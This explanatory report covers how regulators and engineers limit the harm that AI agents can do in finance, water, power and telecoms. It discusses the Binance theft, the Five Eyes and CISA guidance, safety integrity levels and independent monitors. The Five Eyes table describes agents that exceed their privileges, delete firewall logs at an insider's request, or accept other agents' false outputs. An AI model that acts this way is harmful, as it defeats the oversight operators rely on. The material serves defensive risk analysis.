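Financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to agents. FINRA warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents might act without a person's approval, go beyond the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that a firm can't easily reconstruct what happened. It suggested that brokers consider where to require human review and how to record and restrict agents' actions. The report did not create new legal requirements.

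The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and cover agents as well as other kinds of AI. Institutions would judge each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, then apply controls in proportion. This is close to the blast radius rule, but it considers complexity and reliance as well as damage.

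The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan special rules for AI, because its existing rules make firms and their senior managers responsible for outcomes. In January 2026, it opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for consumers, could change retail finance. None of these three regulators proposed a standard limit on how much money an agent may move. A firm that trades through agents in the United States must still comply with Rule 15c3-5, which applies whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model chose the order.

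IMDA suggests requiring approval for payments above a set amount, but some financial work has no amount to cap. One of its examples comes from Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, which has to establish where a wealthy customer's money came from before accepting them. The bank's agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents, and draft a memo for staff. They run only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they can't accept a customer or approve credit.

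A false statement in such a memo could lead the bank to accept stolen money, and the damage wouldn't depend on the size of any one payment. The bank therefore limits what the agents can decide and relies on its staff to check the memos, though IMDA doesn't report how many errors the staff catch.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance reported on 3 November that the intrusion had begun in June. On 20 October, the attackers used one of the company's AI tools in the process of gaining access to two more engineers' computers.

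People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes it to employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking much easier (*Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) mainly warns that AI could make such attacks far more powerful in the future.

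Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took a different view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal argued that only the victim's AI tool was new, and that the other steps, including reusing credentials and using an overly broad permission to deploy software, were familiar and needed no AI. Cybore sells protection against deception in video calls, so it has some interest in which weaknesses get attention, but Segal's account is more specific than the others about what the AI did.

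These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and Roberts were talking about what AI does for attackers in general, while Segal was talking about a tool the victim owned. The use of that tool doesn't show that AI-written code caused the theft, or that the attackers needed the tool. They had been inside for months and might have found another way to reach the same computers.

The AI tool may have made the theft more likely or faster, but the size of the loss depended on what the engineers' access allowed and how much cryptocurrency the attackers could withdraw before something stopped them. Narrower deployment permissions might have prevented the theft with or without the tool. A withdrawal cap could have reduced the loss, provided the attackers couldn't use the same access to remove the cap.

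Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Replenishing the assets can protect customers, but someone still has to bear the loss unless the stolen assets are recovered. A smaller company with the same permissions might have had no reserves to draw on.

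## Critical infrastructure

Power grids, waterworks, phone networks and factories run on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An error in these systems can cause injuries that restoring a backup can't undo.

Suppose a water company that supplies 20,000 homes lets an agent set the chlorine dose. If the agent sets it ten times too high, an engineer can restore the old setting in a minute, but the overdosed water is already in the pipes and some people may have drunk it. Correcting the setting undoes almost none of the harm, so the damage depends on how many people the water reaches and how soon somebody notices.

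Damage can also spread between operators. In a blackout, water pumps stop and phone masts run down their batteries. Once the phones fail, the power company has more trouble directing its repair crews.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Six of their security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, announced. The guidance is meant for governments, infrastructure operators and other industries, and sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

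| Class | What goes wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | The purchasing agent that approves an attacker's payments |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely | A customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, so an attacker who controls one component can reach billing and refunds |
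| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider asked it to "clean up" |
| Structural | Connected agents pass errors to each other | Agents overload the system with repeated planning, then treat each other's false outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the scattered logs don't show which one erred |

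These classes affect different parts of the expected harm. Excess privileges and poor separation increase how much a mistake can affect, while bad behaviour makes a mistake more likely. Poor accountability makes the damage last longer, because a company that can't tell which agent caused an error may shut down the wrong one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value task may be safer than automating it.

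The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error could do serious damage, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, so that approval doesn't depend on the agent recognising a consequential action. For moderate stakes, the guidance recommends that several agents agree before one acts, and for high stakes, that a person approve as well. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

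Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The water company might, for example, keep its old controller ready to take over, even though that would mean maintaining two systems.

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or give any thresholds, so companies could interpret the term very differently. The guidance also acknowledges that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. Much of that work is hard to describe as low-risk, so an operator that followed the advice strictly might have to withdraw agents it already uses.

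### Why Singapore allows more

In IMDA's graded approach, access to sensitive data increases an agent's risk but doesn't rule the agent out. The Bank of Singapore's agents, for example, read wealthy customers' tax filings, a use that would be hard to reconcile with the Five Eyes advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks.

The Five Eyes agencies say they are cautious because standards are immature, security tools have gaps, and tests capture only part of what happens in real use. They also warn that greater autonomy amplifies the effects of design flaws. IMDA allows more because the access that makes agents risky also makes them useful. It therefore concentrates limits and human attention where the possible harm is greatest.

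The two approaches are closer on individual actions, since the Five Eyes guidance also recommends classifying them by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and expanding an agent's autonomy gradually. They differ mainly over how much autonomy an organisation should allow before it has good evidence that the agent is safe. The stricter starting point is more convincing for a waterworks, where a mistake could injure thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, than for a help desk that can correct most of its mistakes.

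### Safety integrity levels

Engineers were matching safeguards to possible harm long before AI agents existed. In 1998, the International Electrotechnical Commission first published IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, describes such systems as an addition to normal process control. The ordinary controller runs the process, and a separate protective system steps in if the process becomes dangerous.

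At the waterworks, the protective system could be a chlorine sensor and a switch that stops the dosing pump when the chlorine level exceeds a fixed limit, whatever dose the agent has requested.

Engineers decide how reliable this protection must be by analysing the hazard. One method in the standard's guidance, called a risk graph, considers four things:

- how severe the harm could be;
- how often people are in a position to suffer it;
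- whether they could avoid it once the danger arises;
- how often the danger would arise without the protection.

A chlorine overdose could make many people ill, and people drink the water every day. Some might notice the smell and stop drinking, but the water company can't count on everyone doing so. These assessments of severity, exposure and avoidance lead to a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with stricter requirements at each higher level.

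For protection that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 2 requires an average chance of failure between one in 1,000 and one in 100 each time it is needed. For protection that acts more often or continuously, it requires a rate between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million hours (about 114 years). Each higher level lowers these limits tenfold.

Suppose the old controller causes a dangerous overdose once in ten years, and the protective system fails one time in 100. On average, an overdose would reach customers once in 1,000 years. If the company replaces the controller with an agent that causes a dangerous overdose once a year, one would reach customers once in 100 years, ten times as often, even though the protective system is as reliable as before. To restore the old level of safety, the company needs protection that fails one time in 1,000, or a better agent.

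IEC 61508 also limits how much a company can rely on its ordinary controller. Unless engineers build the controller to the standard's safety requirements, the company can't claim that the controller will have a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A company therefore can't avoid installing protection by claiming that its agent almost never makes mistakes.

Keeping control and protection separate isn't always possible. As Lundteigen notes, the safety of railway signalling and many machines depends on control functions that operate continuously, so those functions must themselves meet the safety requirements.

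### Certifying a model or a limit around it

It is hard to certify a language model as a protective system by testing it. By the rule of three, about 300 successful trials would support a claim that it fails at most one time in 100, but only if the trials represent the emergencies it will face, including rare combinations of faults. A model that misunderstands one such combination may fail every time that combination occurs. For continuous protection, one system would have to run for about 340 years without failing to support a claim of at most one failure in a million hours.

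Certification also requires more than testing. Engineers can estimate how quickly ordinary electronic parts wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, so IEC 61508 regulates how people specify, write and check safety software. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line from a specification, so engineers can't trace each decision to a requirement and check it. The model may also give different answers to the same question, and an update can change its behaviour.

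Engineers raised similar objections to ordinary software in the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, they worried that it was hard to understand, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. They eventually developed methods that made software acceptable for safety systems, and they might do the same for AI. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, already discusses methods and constraints for AI in safety-related systems, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026).

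An independent limit is much easier to certify because engineers don't need to understand the model. They can raise the chlorine above the limit in a test and check that the pump stops. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar argument for cars, proposing a verifiable monitor that detects when an AI component has failed and puts the car into a safe state. The case for safety then depends on the monitor detecting the failures that matter.

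The limit must also be independent of the agent. If the agent can change the chlorine limit, or if both rely on the same faulty sensor, one error can defeat both. The limit must also be based on a measurement of the danger itself. Opening a drain valve may be harmless when a tank is empty and dangerous when it contains acid. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), a paper on controlling industrial machines in ordinary language, calls this state-dependent command safety. A lock connected to the tank's level sensor can distinguish the two cases, but a filter that reads only the command can't.

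Some dangers don't show up in any single measurement until it is too late. For example, an agent could gradually postpone maintenance across a whole network while every pump is still within its limits. Protection against that kind of mistake depends more on people reviewing the agent's work than on any single measurement.

### AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators four voluntary principles: understand AI's risks, check whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

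An industrial company's computers can be divided into layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom, then local controllers, control-room systems, site-wide systems and, at the top, business networks. Predictive machine learning models typically work in the lower layers, for example by detecting early signs of a fault. Language models typically work in the business layers, on data exported from the equipment.

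The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible information. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Where AI helps control equipment, operators should set limits for safe behaviour and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

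For the water company, this would mean letting the conventional controller set the dose while an agent reads exported data and recommends repairs. CISA and its partners prefer systems that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI a permanent connection into it. An attacker who took over the agent would then have no direct route to the pumps.

An AI system that only makes recommendations can still do harm. In the agencies' fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies identify the risk of replacing equipment too early, but the AI could also miss a failure, which would be worse if the company had cancelled its regular inspections because it trusted the predictions. The example also requires false alarms to be rare, so that operators don't grow tired of them.

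Manual control is a useful fallback only if operators can still do the job. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. The water company could have staff run the plant manually several times a year to find out, before an emergency, whether its fallback works.

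### Autonomous phone networks

Telecoms companies have gone further in handing operations to software. Their industry association, TM Forum, has a scale that divides the work into five parts: noticing what is happening, analysing it, deciding what to do, doing it and setting the goal. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns each part to people, the system or both:

| Level | The system does alone | People and the system share | People do alone |
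|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Assisted | Nothing | Noticing, doing | Analysing, deciding, setting goals |
| 2: Partial | Doing | Noticing, analysing | Deciding, setting goals |
| 3: Conditional | Noticing, doing | Analysing, deciding | Setting goals |
| 4: High | Noticing, analysing, deciding, doing | Setting goals | Nothing |
| 5: Full | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |

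A company can reach Level 4 for one job while people still do most of the others. For example, Australia's broadband company NBN Co received a Level 4 rating in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) reports that its AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause and applies a fix, which it can reverse automatically. The claim that the agent works without human intervention covers only the standard procedure. The same article cites a study of 50 operators, all of which still had people handling exceptions.

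By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Whole networks are much less autonomous. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% said their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3.

Other estimates differ. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* puts most companies at Levels 1 to 2 across all their work. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* found 88% between Levels 1 and 3, while an Accenture study that Fierce Network cites put 79% at Level 0 or 1. Some of the disagreement may come from how the levels are measured, since TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective. But all these estimates suggest few companies run a whole network at Level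 4.

The scores for particular jobs are more informative. Bain, which works with TM Forum on the evaluation tool, analysed self-assessments by 45 operators from 2024 to 2026. Energy saving averaged 3.9, fault management 2.7 and changes to the network 1.9. This looks like the blast radius rule in practice, since a bad network change can cut off customers and emergency calls, while a bad energy-saving decision often only wastes power or weakens a signal.

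Bain, however, attributes the low score for network changes to old systems, equipment from several suppliers and data held by different departments. Companies may therefore keep people involved because automation is difficult, not because they have assessed the possible damage. If those obstacles disappear, autonomy could increase without safety improving.

TM Forum's scale would not reveal this problem because, like many autonomy scales, it leaves out what a mistake could damage.

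### When waiting is the danger

A tree that falls on a power line can cause a short circuit, which may start a fire, destroy equipment or destabilise generators elsewhere on the grid. Protective relays detect the abnormal current and trigger circuit breakers to disconnect the line. On high-voltage lines, this typically takes around a tenth of a second, which is too short for a person to read an approval request.

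As with the infected computer, waiting for approval to disconnect a power line can cost far more than a false alarm. A simple version of the blast radius rule would still require approval, because disconnecting a line can cut off thousands of homes. Suppose a wrong disconnection costs $20,000, and a real fault does $5 million of damage if it continues for the two minutes an operator needs to respond. If one alarm in ten is false, immediate disconnection costs an average of $2,000 per alarm in unnecessary outages. Waiting costs an average of $4.5 million per alarm, even if the operator always makes the right decision. With these invented figures, immediate disconnection is better if at least one alarm in about 250 is real.

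An unnecessary disconnection could still endanger someone who depends on medical equipment at home, so engineers need to keep false alarms rare.

The harm that delay can cause is a reason to automate protection, but not to use a language model for it. A relay responds to a few measurements, and engineers can test its response beforehand. A language model may be too slow and less predictable. CISA and its partners give delay as one reason to limit AI control without human involvement, but adding a person would slow the response further. Conventional automation therefore has to handle faults that need action within a second.

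Reconnecting the line could kill someone if a broken wire is on the ground or a repair crew is touching the line. Because some faults clear by themselves, many grids have devices that briefly disconnect an overhead line and then reconnect it. Engineers can turn off this automatic reconnection when crews are at work or the fire risk is high. An agent could help plan the reconnection, but even if the system disconnects power automatically, a person should confirm that the line is safe and approve restoring power.

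Other emergencies leave a person limited time to intervene. Suppose one power line fails and another can carry the extra load for ten minutes before it overheats. An agent could spend the first minute preparing options for the operator. If nobody responds by the eighth minute, conventional software could carry out a plan that engineers approved beforehand, such as reducing the supply to certain factories. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a person stops it in time. The power company has to choose what happens when nobody responds, because the second line will overheat if nothing is done.

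Individual approval can also be impractical when a system makes many small decisions. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to Fierce Network. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would have taken a person 250 hours. People can instead approve a range of adjustments before a storm, then monitor overall coverage and stop the system if coverage gets worse.

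The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. This works when stopping is safe. At the waterworks, stopping the chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but if the water keeps flowing, untreated water will eventually reach customers. The protective system therefore needs to raise an alarm as well as stop the pump, and the company needs a tested way to resume treatment. A conventional controller could take over at a fixed, safe dose while staff find out what went wrong. If the controller also fails, staff may have to stop the water supply before the clean water in the storage tanks runs out.
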